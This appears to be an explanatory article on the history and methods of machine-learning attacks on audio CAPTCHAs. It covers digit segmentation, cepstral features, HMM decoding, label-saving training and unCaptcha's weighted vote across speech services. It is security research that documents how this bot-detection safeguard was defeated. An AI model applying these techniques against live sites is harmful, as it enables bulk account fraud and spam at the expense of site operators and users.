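# Automated solving of audio CAPTCHAs with machine learning: how it works and why it succeeds

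## What an audio CAPTCHA is and what counts as breaking it

A CAPTCHA is a test that a computer generates and grades, and that most people can pass but current computer programs fail. Websites use CAPTCHAs to protect services that are easy to abuse in bulk, such as free email accounts, ticket sales and online polls. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing Test to Tell Computers and Humans Apart". A computer judges a CAPTCHA, whereas in Alan Turing's original test a human judge questions two players and tries to work out which one is the computer.

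A November 1999 poll shows why websites wanted CAPTCHAs. The news site Slashdot asked which graduate school in computer science was the best, and students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote for their own. Each of the two universities received more than 21,000 votes, and no other school reached 1,000, according to von Ahn, Blum and Langford's *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically* (2004). The paper also explains that the word "Public" in the name refers to a security requirement. A CAPTCHA should hold up even against someone who knows its code and data, with only the random choices behind each challenge kept secret.

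Most CAPTCHAs are visual. *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (Guerar, Verderame and colleagues, 2021) dates the first practical example to 1997, when the search engine AltaVista began showing visitors distorted text that the character-reading software of the day could not read. Blind visitors cannot read it either. Many use a screen reader, software that speaks a page's text aloud, but it cannot read an image designed to defeat software. Websites normally attach a written description to an image for these visitors, but describing the text in a CAPTCHA would give away the answer. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), from the web standards body W3C, describes the compromise in W3C's accessibility guidelines, which let a site leave the answer out of the description if it states what the image is for and offers another version that uses a different sense.

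In practice, the alternative to a visual CAPTCHA has been an audio one. *Attacks as Defenses* (2022) describes audio as one of the only ways for visually impaired people to complete a CAPTCHA. *When Being Wrong Is Right* (Bao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google and Amazon still support audio challenges in their commercial services, reCAPTCHA and AWS WAF.

### What the visitor hears

According to Google's *Accessibility* help page, a visitor who meets a visual challenge can press a button for an audio one, press play, and type the numbers in the recording. A wrong answer brings up a new recording. AWS's *CAPTCHA puzzle language support* describes Amazon's version, which plays spoken instructions about what to type, with background noise over them.

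The recordings themselves have varied a good deal. Bursztein, Beauxis and colleagues, in *The Failure of Noise-Based Non-Continuous Audio Captchas*, a study from 2011, catalogued six commercial schemes of the time:

| Scheme | Content | Voice | Noise | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorize.net | 5 letters or digits | Female | Almost none | 5.0 s |
| Digg | 5 letters | Female | Steady hiss | 6.8 s |
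| eBay | 6 digits | Various | Steady noise and background speech | 4.4 s |
| Microsoft | 10 digits | Various | Steady noise and several conversations at once | 7.1 s |
| reCAPTCHA | 8 digits | Various | Conversations, plus stray voices that resemble digits | 25.3 s |
| Yahoo | 7 digits | A child | Other children talking | 18.0 s |

Irregular pauses keep a program from predicting when the next digit will come. Changing speakers makes the digits harder to recognize for a program tuned to one voice. Noise masks the digits, and Bursztein and colleagues sort it into three kinds: constant noise, such as a hiss or a buzz; regular noise, such as unintelligible chatter, which changes over time but keeps a similar energy and rhythm; and semantic noise, which sounds like a spoken digit but isn't one. Semantic noise also includes music and singing. Tam, Hyde and colleagues report in *Breaking Audio CAPTCHAs*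 that Google's challenge in 2008 used voices played backwards and had one speaker read the digits, say "once again", and repeat them.

All of this affects human listeners too. W3C points out that a person can keep looking at a distorted picture until it makes sense, but has to replay a sound. Human success rates on some schemes have been below 50%.

Every scheme in the table is a transcription challenge, in which the visitor writes down what the speaker says. A rule challenge requires one more step. Bao and colleagues describe several rule challenges designed by Fanelle and colleagues. In one, the listener keeps a running total through a string of spoken additions and subtractions. In another, the listener counts how often a given character occurs in a spoken sequence, and in a third, how many of a series of everyday sounds come from, for example, birds. *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions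 in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ding, Wan and colleagues, 2026) calls the two types content-based and rule-based. It classes the audio challenges of Google, Geetest and MTCaptcha as content-based and that of Arkose Labs as rule-based. The distinction matters for a solver, a program that produces an answer without human help. Speech-to-text software gives the solver the whole answer to a transcription challenge, but the solver must still do the arithmetic after transcribing the spoken sums, and it can't use transcription to count bird sounds because they contain no speech.

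### The premise behind the noise

Nobody can prove that a CAPTCHA is secure. The human brain passes the test, so some procedure for passing it exists, and a designer can only rely on a task that current programs do badly. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues made this explicit in *CAPTCHA*, a more formal paper from 2003, which bases a CAPTCHA's security on a problem that AI researchers agree they cannot yet solve.

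Audio CAPTCHAs relied on the difficulty of recognising speech in noise. Lippmann (1997) compared people with the speech recognition systems of the day on six collections of recordings. The machines often made more than ten times as many errors, even on clear speech read aloud in quiet conditions, and noise widened the gap. In *A reverse turing test using speech*, Kochanski, Lopresti and Shih (2002) based a test on this gap. They designed it for spoken-language services, which they expected to attract the same abuse as websites. They analysed 18 sets of distortions to see which ones hurt machines more than people, and found a variety of ways to make the task hard for machines. They also found that people and recognisers make different kinds of mistakes, which gives a designer a second way to tell them apart.

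Bursztein and colleagues credit this benchmark with guiding the design of the audio CAPTCHAs that followed. Its premise, that people recognise spoken digits in noise better than speech recognition does, was well supported in 2002. But that comparison was with the general speech recognisers of the time, so it did not show how well a program trained on one website's noise, or a later recogniser, would do. According to AlphaGalileo's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, Eleanor Chodroff of the University of Zurich and Chloe Patman of Cambridge have since compared two modern systems with native British listeners, and some current systems have begun to match people in noise.

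Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text. A typical system cuts the sound into very short slices and measures how much energy each slice has at different frequencies. According to Ding and colleagues, early systems then passed these measurements through a chain of separate parts. A neural network might score how well a slice matched each speech sound, while a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences, tracked which sounds tend to follow which. Newer systems use a single network, trained on very large collections of speech, to convert sound directly into text. Both kinds of system must be able to recognise almost any word in the language.

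A digit CAPTCHA has only ten possible words, so a solver can use a narrower technique called supervised classification. Someone collects short clips and labels each with the digit spoken. Software converts every clip into a list of numbers describing its sound, and a training procedure adjusts a decision rule until it assigns the right labels to most of the lists. A common method is to train ten yes-or-no classifiers, one for each digit, and give a new clip the label whose classifier produces the highest score. A fair test measures accuracy on clips held back from training. Tam and colleagues, for instance, collected 1,000 recordings from each site they studied, trained on 900 and tested on the other 100. Each clip must contain one digit, so the solver first has to cut the recording at the right places, a step called segmentation.

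### From single digits to whole challenges

A website accepts or rejects the whole answer, so per-digit accuracy can be misleading. If a solver identifies each digit correctly with probability *p*, it passes a ten-digit challenge with probability *p*^10. At *p* = 0.9, that is 0.35, or about one challenge in three.

Some schemes forgive a mistake. Bock, Patel and Hughey, in *unCaptcha*, a 2017 study of reCAPTCHA, report that its ten-digit audio challenge required 90% accuracy, which means nine digits out of ten. There are ten places where the single error could fall, and each of those cases has probability *p*^9(1 − *p*), so the machine success rate becomes

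*p*^10 + 10*p*^9(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.9 this is 0.35 + 0.39, or 74%, so allowing one wrong digit more than doubles the solver's success rate. A designer would accept that because it also helps human visitors. A person who hears each digit correctly 97% of the time gets all ten right on only 74% of challenges, but passes 97% of them if one mistake is allowed.

Both formulas assume independence, meaning that an error on one digit doesn't change the chance of an error on the next. In practice errors cluster, and Bursztein and colleagues give two reasons. If the solver misses the first digit of 1234, every later digit is in the wrong position and counts as a mistake, even if the classifier recognised it correctly. Some recordings are also noisier than others, so a recording with an early mistake is more likely to contain others. Because the errors are concentrated in a few recordings, more of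 the rest are solved perfectly than independence would predict. On Microsoft's ten-digit challenge, their solver had a per-digit accuracy of 89.58%, which would give a whole-challenge success rate of 33% if errors were independent. The measured rate was 49%. On Yahoo's seven-digit challenge, the predicted rate was 13% and the measured rate was 45%.

Allowing one mistake also helps a solver less when its errors cluster in the same recordings. With one of their methods, Tam and colleagues matched 39% of reCAPTCHA's eight-digit answers exactly, and 58% when they allowed one mistake. If the errors had been independent, the second figure would have been about 78%. The test set held only 100 recordings, but the gap is large, and the solver's wrong answers were usually off by more than one digit.

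Segmentation errors lower the success rate further. In distorted text, the solver has to find the letters before it can read them. Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005), in *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, therefore calculated success as the segmentation rate multiplied by the recognition rate raised to the power of the number of characters. For one seven-character scheme, that gave 0.888 × 0.959^7, or 66%. The same reasoning applies to audio. The 49% for Microsoft covers only the recordings that the solver segmented correctly, about 81% of the total, so the success rate across all challenges is closer to 39%.

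### How often a solver has to succeed

A solver that passes a fraction *q* of challenges needs 1/*q* attempts per success on average, or 100 attempts at a 1% pass rate. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after about 300. Whether 100 attempts is a lot depends on who is making them, so researchers have never settled on one threshold for calling a scheme broken.

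The strictest figure in common use comes from Chellapilla and colleagues, who wrote that automatic scripts should succeed no more than once in 10,000 tries, while people should succeed about 90% of the time. They argued that because a failed attempt costs a program almost nothing, even a test that machines pass only 1% of the time may not keep them out. They based the limit on the cost of hiring people to solve the tests. They estimated that a sign-up test for an email account adds at most 0.002 cents to the cost of each spam message, and that a message brings in at least 0.0025 cents. A spammer could therefore pay human solvers and still make a profit, so a program presumably becomes attractive once it is cheaper than hiring people.

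Bursztein and colleagues counted a CAPTCHA as broken at a 1% success rate. They assumed an attacker who controls a botnet, a network of possibly millions of hijacked computers, and can easily make 100 attempts for each fraudulent account. Tam and colleagues considered 5% enough for a similar reason, that a program can keep trying. Bock and colleagues required more than 50% because they assumed an attacker with only one computer and one internet address, who cannot fail many times.

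The threshold therefore depends on the attacker and the site at least as much as on the recording. A site that blocks an address after a few wrong answers can use a scheme that would be useless on a site with no such limit. A small gain in success rate can also matter more than a large one. Going from 60% to 90% saves an attacker about half an attempt per success, while going from 0.1% to 1% saves 900. Even a solver that gets only half its digits right passes a ten-digit challenge 1.1% of the time if one error is allowed, which is enough to break the scheme by the 1% standard.

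A general defense is to make visitors pass more than one challenge. If the best program succeeds 10% of the time, von Ahn and colleagues note, requiring two passes in a row lowers its success rate to 1%. They show that repetition can widen any gap between human and program success rates, however small. But the number of challenges needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. People have to complete all of these challenges, and they also make mistakes. Tam and colleagues put the human success rate on reCAPTCHA's audio version at 70%. At that rate, fewer than half of visitors would pass two in a row.

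## Solvers trained on a single scheme

An attacker needs only a program that can tell ten digits apart through one website's noise, not a general speech recogniser. Between 2008 and 2014, researchers built several of these narrow solvers and broke almost every scheme they tried.

That work is now dated, and many of the recordings are no longer in use. Digg had replaced its own challenge with reCAPTCHA by November 2011, according to The Register's *Popular CAPTCHAs easily defeated* (2011). Google switched reCAPTCHA from spoken digits to phrases after Bock and colleagues told the company about their solver.

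### Finding the digits and naming them

Most of these solvers worked in two stages, segmentation and then classification.

A solver can usually use loudness alone to cut a recording into digits. It measures the average energy in successive short windows, and each spoken digit appears as a hill in the resulting curve. A steady hiss raises the whole curve by about the same amount, so the hills stay where they were. Background chatter makes the curve jagged, but its bumps are shorter than a digit, so a longer averaging window smooths them out. Bursztein and colleagues argue that designers can't prevent this by using longer bursts of chatter, because people can only follow the digits if the bursts are much shorter than a digit. A fixed answer length also helps the solver detect mistakes. If it finds seven hills in a six-digit recording, it can change the window and cut again.

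To name a piece, the solver needs a description that stays roughly the same whenever anyone says "four". The raw sound wave varies too much. A Fourier transform, which breaks a sound down into the frequencies it contains, does better, but it mixes two things together. The speaker's vocal cords set the pitch of the voice, and the shape of the mouth and throat strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. It is mostly the shape that distinguishes one digit from another. At each frequency *f* the two effects multiply:

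|*X*(*f*)| = |*E*(*f*)| × |*H*(*f*)|,

where *X* is the recorded sound, *E* is the contribution of the vocal cords and *H* that of the mouth and throat. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The *H* part changes slowly from one frequency to the next and the *E* part changes quickly, so a second transform sends them to different places in the list of numbers. The result is known as the cepstrum. On Yahoo's recordings, Bursztein and colleagues identified 34% of digits from the plain Fourier transform and did not solve a single whole challenge. With the cepstrum they identified 75% of digits and solved 45% of challenges.

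The classification is easy because there are only ten possible answers. A random guess at a digit is right 10% of the time, and even a small collection of recordings contains many examples of each digit. For example, 300 labeled eight-digit recordings give the solver 2,400 spoken digits to learn from, or about 240 of each.

### Three websites in 2008

Tam and colleagues knew of no earlier formal evaluation of audio CAPTCHAs. Wintercore Labs had claimed on its blog in March 2008 that it could break Google's audio CAPTCHA, but Tam and colleagues could not establish whether its process was fully automatic.

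The solver trained on recordings with transcripts that marked where each word fell. On the test recordings, which had no such transcripts, it took the loudest stretch it had not yet labelled, classified it as a digit, a letter or noise, and repeated this until it had a full answer. The study compared three classifiers. AdaBoost combines many very simple rules into one decision. A support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between differently labelled clips. The nearest-neighbour method gives a new clip the label of the training clip it most resembles. The table shows the best result for each, first for exact answers and then with one mistake allowed.

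| Site | AdaBoost | SVM | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 66% / 90% | 67% / 92% | 26% / 62% |
| Digg | 0% / 0% | 71% / 96% | 49% / 90% |
| reCAPTCHA | 10% / 27% | 45% / 58% | 25% / 43% |

With only 100 test recordings per site, each figure could easily be off by several points, so AdaBoost and the SVM are effectively tied on Google. Only reCAPTCHA was known for certain to accept answers with one mistake, so the figures for fully correct answers are safer to use for Google and Digg. AdaBoost's failure on Digg probably came from the training data, because each of its classifiers had many clips of noise and very few of the letter it had to detect.

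Digg was the easiest of the three even though it used the largest set of characters. One woman read all of them over a noise like running water, which produced no peaks in the signal. Google's background voices, played backwards, did produce peaks, but Google reused the same background noise. Google also played each sequence twice, and the solver needed only one copy. The classifiers always found the phrase "once again" between the copies first. reCAPTCHA had a larger selection of noise, many speakers and the longest answers.

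By the time the paper appeared, reCAPTCHA had already added distortion and widened its vocabulary to the numbers 0 to 99. The larger vocabulary was a sensible response to this kind of solver because it leaves fewer training examples per word. Tam and colleagues instead proposed using phrases of four to six words from old radio programmes, because people can use context to fill in a word they can't hear clearly, and random digits provide no context.

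### Decaptcha

*Decaptcha* (Bursztein and Bethard, 2009) compared a general recogniser with a specialised solver on eBay's six-digit challenge. Sphinx, a freely available speech recogniser, solved 1.0% of 10,000 test recordings. Bursztein and Bethard's own program, also called Decaptcha, solved 75.1%.

Sphinx gave no answer for more than 96% of the recordings. A version tuned for digits did even worse than the general one, with a success rate of 0.3%. The researchers think this is probably because the general version was trained on a wider variety of noise and pronunciation. If so, a short list of possible answers was not enough by itself, and training on eBay's own noise made the difference.

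eBay also let visitors reload the same six digits with new voices and new noise. This helps someone who misheard, but it also meant that the authors could label one answer and get a large number of labelled recordings. Variety in the answers turned out to matter more than the number of recordings. Training on 100 versions of each of six challenges gave a success rate of 65.6%, while 500 versions of each of three gave only 59.6%. Reloading helped after training too. When the solver took the most common answer across five versions of a challenge, it was right 98.8% of the time. Limits on each visitor help against this kind of attack: in a simulation where eBay allowed ten downloads per internet address and refused the address after one wrong answer, the solver averaged 5.7 successes per address.

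Two years later, Bursztein and colleagues extended Decaptcha to six schemes. The hardest took about 300 labelled recordings and 20 minutes of training, after which a single desktop computer could solve tens of challenges per minute. The paper's success rates, including the 49% for Microsoft, count only recordings that the program cut into the right number of pieces, so the last column below gives the rate for all challenges.

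| Scheme | Right number of pieces | Characters correct | Challenges solved, of those cut correctly | Challenges solved, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorize.net | 100% | 97% | 89% | 89% |
| eBay | 86% | 92% | 83% | 71% |
| Microsoft | 81% | 90% | 49% | 39% |
| Yahoo | 99% | 75% | 45% | 45% |
| Digg | 100% | 77% | 41% | 41% |
| reCAPTCHA | 99.9% | 40% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The 2011 paper presents its eBay result as an improvement from 75% to 82%, but the first number covers all challenges and the second only those with six pieces. Measured the same way both times, the success rate fell from 75% to 71% for all challenges and from 92% to 83% for those with six pieces. The two tests used different recordings, so the figures don't show that the solver got worse, but they don't support the claim of improvement either.

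reCAPTCHA largely held. Its 1.5% is just above the authors' own threshold of 1%, and since they hand-checked only 200 test recordings for the hardest schemes, it represents about three solved challenges at most. Decaptcha found eight pieces in nearly every recording, but they were often not the right eight. reCAPTCHA's stray voices had the same loudness and frequencies as a digit, and only their meaning set them apart. A two-stage solver has to decide where to cut before it has recognised anything, so it cannot use meaning to decide.

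People had trouble with these recordings as well. The authors hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and accepted a label only when three workers independently gave the same answer. They submitted 10,000 new recordings each from Microsoft, reCAPTCHA and Yahoo, and only about 10% met that standard. Three workers sometimes agreed on a wrong answer, and the authors estimated that almost a third of the accepted Microsoft labels were wrong. They left out Google's own challenge because they could not get reliable labels for it, and they judged it too hard for people to work as a CAPTCHA. The schemes' order of difficulty was similar for the workers and the solver, with reCAPTCHA the hardest for both.

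### Which noise hurts a solver

Commercial schemes differ in too many ways to show the effect of noise alone. Bursztein and colleagues therefore generated 4.2 million artificial challenges, using a method Kochanski and colleagues published with their 2002 benchmark. Each challenge had six spoken digits, and the noise ranged from very faint to louder than the speech.

Constant noise reduced the solver's success most sharply once the noise was nearly as loud as the digits, but people can't make out the digits at that level either. Regular noise made little difference. With echoes, crackle or a simulated bad connection, the solver answered more than 80% of the challenges it could segment, at every volume. The exception was a rapid series of short bursts of hiss, which lowered that figure to 64% at worst. The most resistant recordings used semantic noise, in this case a Chopin polonaise, Gregorian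 chant and a Nina Simone song.

They concluded that computers may cope with constant and regular noise better than people do. If that is right, making this noise louder would stop people from solving the CAPTCHA before it stopped programs. They recommended that designers look into semantic noise, because people can choose which of several voices to follow.

That recommendation is less certain than the finding behind it. People don't mistake a piano for a digit, so their ability to pick out one voice helps them a lot with the artificial recordings. But the stray voices in reCAPTCHA did sound like digits, and the workers made many errors on that scheme. The authors thought the protection might be temporary. A solver that cut up the audio and recognised the digits at the same time could tell a digit from a stray voice, although in 2011 such solvers were harder to build and had received little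 attention.

### reCAPTCHA in the summer of 2012

A year later a hacker group beat reCAPTCHA without solving that problem. DC949's *Stiltwalker* describes a program that passed 99.1% of reCAPTCHA's audio challenges in May 2012. The program used a neural network, but because the number of challenges in circulation was limited, it could also look up the answer to a repeated recording without analysing the speech. Gizmodo's *How Hackers Nearly Took Down Google’s reCaptcha System* notes that the group exploited several shortcomings rather than a single vulnerability. The 99.1% therefore reflected how Google ran the service as much as how well the network recognised digits.

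Google replaced the challenge with a much more complex one just before the group presented its work, according to Hackaday's *Stiltwalker beat audio reCAPTCHA* (2012). The exchange went on for six weeks. DC949 kept a timeline:

| Date in 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Google introduces a harder version; two and a half hours later the group releases its solver for the old one |
| 30 June | The group passes 60.95% of a newer version, with twelve digits in three tight clusters |
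| 1 July | Google goes back to the harder version from May |
| 4 July | The group passes 59.4% of that version |
| 7 July | Google introduces a new set of words |
| 26 July | The group has no solver for the current version, and its members get 0 out of 30 by ear |

The clusters were meant to make segmentation harder. Digits within a cluster were so close together that they sometimes overlapped, and the hills in the loudness curve merged. But the curve still showed where each cluster was, and since every cluster held four digits, the group cut it into four equal parts. Although the cuts were crude, the neural network still identified most of the digits. The return to the May version lasted less than three days. The group said that its method still worked for the new words and only needed examples of them.

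DC949 attributed the fall from 99% to 60% to having labelled fewer recordings the second time, and expected to do better with more, so the fall shouldn't be read as a gain in security. Each redesign delayed the solver by roughly the time it took a few people to listen to the new recordings and write down the answers. The last one held for longer because the group's members couldn't work out the answers themselves. They were willing and practised listeners and still failed 30 times in a row, so most visitors presumably couldn't pass it either.

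Some later accounts confuse this sequence. Bock and colleagues describe the May 2012 target as the original version of reCAPTCHA's audio test, but the version that Tam and colleagues broke in 2008 was older, and reCAPTCHA had replaced it before their paper came out. Google's changes did not protect other companies' audio CAPTCHAs. By late July the group had trained its network on three more schemes, and the network passed 95% of PayPal's challenges, 94% of NuCaptcha's and 61% of Securimage's.

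### Digits without gaps

By 2013 the digits in reCAPTCHA's recordings overlapped, according to a survey by Guerar and colleagues. Image CAPTCHAs had made a similar change, to letters that touch. In *HMM-based CAPTCHA Breaker for Overlapped Symbols*, a 2014 paper on image CAPTCHAs, Sano, Otsuka and Okuno explain the reasoning behind this design with Sayre's paradox: a program can't divide a word into letters until it has recognised them, and can't recognise them until it has divided the word.

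Hidden Markov models avoid the paradox because they do both jobs at once. Sano and colleagues trained a small model for each symbol. In the audio case, that is a chain of states, where each state stands for one stretch of a spoken digit and has its own probabilities for the sounds it can produce. Join the chains for "four", "seven" and "one" end to end, and the result is a model of the whole answer 471. For any candidate answer *W*, the solver can then calculate *P*(*O* | *W*), the probability that the joined model would produce the observed recording *O*. It chooses

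*Ŵ* = arg max *P*(*O* | *W*),

which means the answer that makes the recording most probable. No candidate gets a head start, because the website picks its digits at random. With eight digits there are 100 million candidates, but a standard search procedure finds the best one without scoring each separately. The boundaries between digits come out of the same calculation, at the points where the best path leaves one chain and enters the next, so the solver never has to look for gaps.

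On the 2013 audio version, this method passed 52% of challenges, largely because reCAPTCHA tolerated one mistake. *Reducing the Cost of Breaking Audio CAPTCHAs by Active and Semi-Supervised Learning* (Darnstädt, Meutzner and Kolossa, 2014) reports error rates of 48% with one mistake allowed and 83% for exact answers. So the solver got only 17% of the recordings completely right, and was off by a single digit in another 35%. The allowance Google made for human listeners tripled its success rate. *HMM-based Attacks on Google's ReCAPTCHA with Continuous Visual and Audio Symbols* (Sano, Otsuka and colleagues, 2015), a longer version of the work, reports a higher success rate of 58.75% for audio, against 31.75% for images.

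Overlapping digits were meant to prevent solvers from separating one digit from the next, a step every earlier solver depended on. The overlap stopped solvers that looked for gaps, but Sano and colleagues, who had only 400 labelled recordings, still built a working solver with an off-the-shelf speech recognition toolkit.

### The price of labels

Labelling was the main remaining expense. Anyone could download recordings almost for free, but a person had to listen to each one and type out the digits. Darnstädt and colleagues asked how much of the labelling an attacker could skip.

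The training combined active learning with semi-supervised learning. In active learning, the program selects the recordings for which its predictions have the lowest confidence, and a person labels only those. In semi-supervised learning, the program labels the remaining recordings itself, trains on those labels, and repeats the process with the improved model. Some of its labels are wrong, but if the first model is reasonably good, the correct ones outweigh them.

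They developed the method on a public collection of digits in background noise. With 150 labelled words and about 1,350 unlabelled ones, the semi-supervised program failed on 21% of sequences. A program trained without the unlabelled recordings needed more than 500 labelled words to do as well. They then tried the March 2014 version of reCAPTCHA, which Google had changed again so that synthetic male and female voices read six to 12 digits in unnaturally fast blocks. Combining the two ideas gave an error rate of 46% with 200 to 399 labelled words, while ordinary training needed 600 to 799 to reach 45%. This cut the labelling work roughly in half, but results varied a good deal from run to run, so the reduction is less certain than on the public collection.

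At its best, their system got 61% of reCAPTCHA's challenges exactly right, even though the challenges had a variable number of digits read at high speed. Sano and colleagues got 17% in 2013 with a similar number of labels. The two groups collected their recordings at different times, so some of the difference may come from Google's changes to reCAPTCHA rather than from a better solver.

They suggested that designers scatter irrelevant words from a large vocabulary among the digits. A program would then have low confidence in its answers to nearly every recording, even those whose digits it already had right, so its confidence could no longer be used to pick out the recordings worth a person's time. Like Bursztein and colleagues, who recommended similar semantic noise, they expected people to cope by listening only for the digits.

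That defence makes training harder, so it only helps if the attacker has to train a solver. *Aura-CAPTCHA* (2025) cites tests in which general speech recognisers reached 97% to 99% accuracy on digit challenges. Ding and colleagues now assume an attacker who uses off-the-shelf models without training them on the website's own recordings.

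## General speech recognition and audio language models as solvers

General speech recognisers were still poor at audio CAPTCHAs in 2009, when Sphinx failed on nearly all of eBay's challenges. Over roughly the next decade, the recognisers that companies built for dictation, subtitles and voice assistants became good enough for attackers to use without labelling recordings or training a solver for each website.

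General speech recognisers differ from purpose-built CAPTCHA solvers mainly in how much speech they are trained on. Bursztein and colleagues needed about 300 labelled recordings for their hardest scheme, or around two hours of sound. According to AlphaGalileo, Meta trained its recogniser wav2vec 2.0 on 960 hours of English, or 40 days. OpenAI trained the default version of its recogniser, Whisper, on more than 75 years of speech, and the version that outperformed human listeners in noise on more than 500 years. Collections that large presumably include many recordings with bad microphones, strong accents, background music and people interrupting one another. Training on them covers much of what a CAPTCHA designer adds to a recording, even if the recogniser has never processed a CAPTCHA.

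### Six recognisers and a vote

The services available in 2016 and 2017 were not yet that good. Naked Security reported in March 2017 that a researcher had used Google's speech recognition against Google's own audio challenge. Bock and colleagues describe a similar program from 2016, ReBreakCaptcha, which sent the whole recording to a single Google service. Its author reported success on challenges of four or five digits but published no success rate. Google then lengthened the challenge to ten digits, distorted each one and required nine correct answers. Bock and colleagues presume that these changes stopped the program.

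Their own program, unCaptcha, used six services instead of one and sent them each digit separately. Cutting the recording was easy, because Google had put its distortion inside the digits and left silence between them. (The full system also had to obtain the recording from the website.)

The replies were harder to use, because many of them weren't numbers. A general recogniser is designed for continuous speech, and given half a second of distorted sound, it might return "free" when the speaker said "three". The services didn't limit their replies to the ten possible digits, so Bock and colleagues corrected them with a list of 129 words and parts of words, each matched to a digit. Some entries, such as "too" and "for", sound exactly like a digit, while others, such as "free" and "mine", are only close.

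How much this helped depended on the service:

| Service | Per-digit accuracy, replies as returned | Per-digit accuracy, with the sound-alike list |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 55.6% | 55.8% |
| Wit | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Bing | 44.1% | 66.7% |
| IBM | 31.6% | 62.7% |
| Google Speech API | 21.3% | 28.1% |
| Sphinx | 6.6% | 31.9% |

IBM's accuracy doubled because it had often returned wrong words that sounded close to the right answer. Google Cloud's accuracy barely improved, since nearly all its usable output was already a digit or an exact sound-alike.

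A weighted vote then chose among the six answers for each digit. An answer counted for more if it came from a service that had done well in earlier trials, or if the word closely resembled its digit. "Fine" carried little weight because it could be a distorted five or nine. The digit with the largest total won. The next table shows the results as the researchers added services to the vote.

| Services in the vote | Per-digit accuracy | Machine success rate |
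|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud only | 55.8% | 2.2% |
| Bing and IBM | 82.9% | 47.3% |
| Bing, IBM and Google Cloud | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| The same, plus Wit | 91.4% | 78.1% |
| The same, plus Sphinx | 91.9% | 80.1% |
| All six | 92.0% | 80.3% |
| All six, counting unrecognised digits as 6 | 93.4% | 85.2% |

Unrelated errors would mostly explain the large improvement from using two services instead of one. With the sound-alike list, Bing was wrong on 33% of digits and IBM on 37%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 12% of digits, and at least one would be right on the other 88%. The vote reached 83%, close to that limit. This suggests that a service that failed usually returned nothing usable rather than a wrong digit, so the other service's answer decided the vote.

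The starting point of 2% is also too low. Google Cloud was the best service before the correction for sound-alikes, but Bing was better after it, and Bing's 66.7% accuracy per digit corresponds to a machine success rate of about 10%. The fairer comparison is a rise from 10% to 80%, which is still large.

The last row comes from a crude rule that counted every unrecognised digit as a six, because the services missed six more often than any other digit. Bock and colleagues seem to have noticed this pattern in the test results themselves, so 80% is the more cautious estimate of how the program would do on new recordings. But a rule this simple would probably work on those too.

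unCaptcha passed 85.15% of the 459 hardest-level reCAPTCHA audio challenges it was tested on, with a sampling error of about three percentage points either way. It took an average of 5.42 seconds per challenge, while the recordings lasted about 19 seconds.

The formula for challenges that forgive one mistake closely matches this result. With *p* = 0.9341, it gives 0.506 + 0.357 = 0.863, or about 86%, one point above the measured rate. The formula failed badly for older schemes, where errors clustered, but it works here because of how Google assembled the challenges. About 13% of the digits in the sample were repeats of earlier clips, and Bock and colleagues estimated from this that Google drew at random from a stock of about 3,600 clips of each digit. A badly distorted clip could therefore appear next to a clear one, and the silence between them kept a mistake on one digit from shifting the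 rest.

unCaptcha did not do away with labelled data altogether. Bock and colleagues solved almost 100 challenges by hand to draw up their list of sound-alikes, which means they listened to nearly a thousand digits. That is more than Darnstädt and colleagues needed for some of their trained solvers in 2014. But a list of words that sound like English digits is useful against any English digit CAPTCHA, whereas a classifier trained on one website's noise has to start again on the next.

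They also built an older kind of solver for comparison, in case the speech services refused to transcribe CAPTCHA recordings. It compared each digit with examples from 250 hand-labelled challenges and chose the closest match. It passed 51% of challenges, and one person could have labelled the examples in under an hour and a half. General speech recognition was clearly better in 2017, but digit challenges were weak enough that an attacker could have managed without it.

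### From digits to phrases

Google responded by replacing the digits with spoken phrases. Bock and colleagues had recommended a larger vocabulary as an immediate fix. Their list of sound-alikes depended on there being only ten possible answers. If any word could occur, "free" might be correct, and a program would have no way to detect when it was an error.

Switching from digits to phrases did not protect reCAPTCHA. In December 2018, Bock and colleagues announced a second version of unCaptcha that passed around 90% of the phrase challenges, compared with 85% for digits. The announcement doesn't give the number of recordings tested, so the five-point difference shouldn't carry much weight.

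The reason lies in how a recogniser chooses between similar words. For a recording *O*, a traditional recogniser looks for the word sequence

*Ŵ* = arg max *P*(*O* | *W*) *P*(*W*).

For random digits, Sano and colleagues needed only *P*(*O* | *W*), which measures how well the sound fits the words. *P*(*W*) is the probability that someone would say those words, whatever the sound. It is very informative for ordinary sentences.

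When noise makes "three" and "free" fit a sound equally well, a recogniser can use the surrounding words to choose between them. In "the meeting starts at ... o'clock", "three" might be a thousand times more likely than "free", so the recogniser would choose "free" only if the sound favoured it by more than a thousand to one. Random digits don't provide this kind of context. Newer neural recognisers learn which words tend to go together from the sentences in their training data, although they don't calculate the fit to the sound and the likelihood of the words separately.

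Tam and colleagues proposed using phrases in audio CAPTCHAs in 2008 because context helps human listeners. But phrases only protect a website if context doesn't help programs as well. In 2017, Bock and colleagues recommended a wider vocabulary but wrote that phrases were not a lasting solution, because neural recognisers were learning to use context too.

Google's switch from digits to phrases also removed two obstacles for solvers. They no longer had to cut the recording into pieces or send the recogniser isolated fragments, which the 2017 services handled badly. They could instead send whole phrases, which general recognisers are built to transcribe.

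Random words might protect an audio CAPTCHA better than natural phrases. *Aura-CAPTCHA* proposes a test with synthetic spoken prompts made from randomly chosen words and numbers, and Whisper "tiny", the smallest version of Whisper, passed the audio part 42% of the time. Random words give a recogniser less context, which fits the explanation above. However, *Aura-CAPTCHA* also varies the sound of the prompts, so the result doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from the words. A 42% success rate is also still high for a program that costs almost nothing to run.

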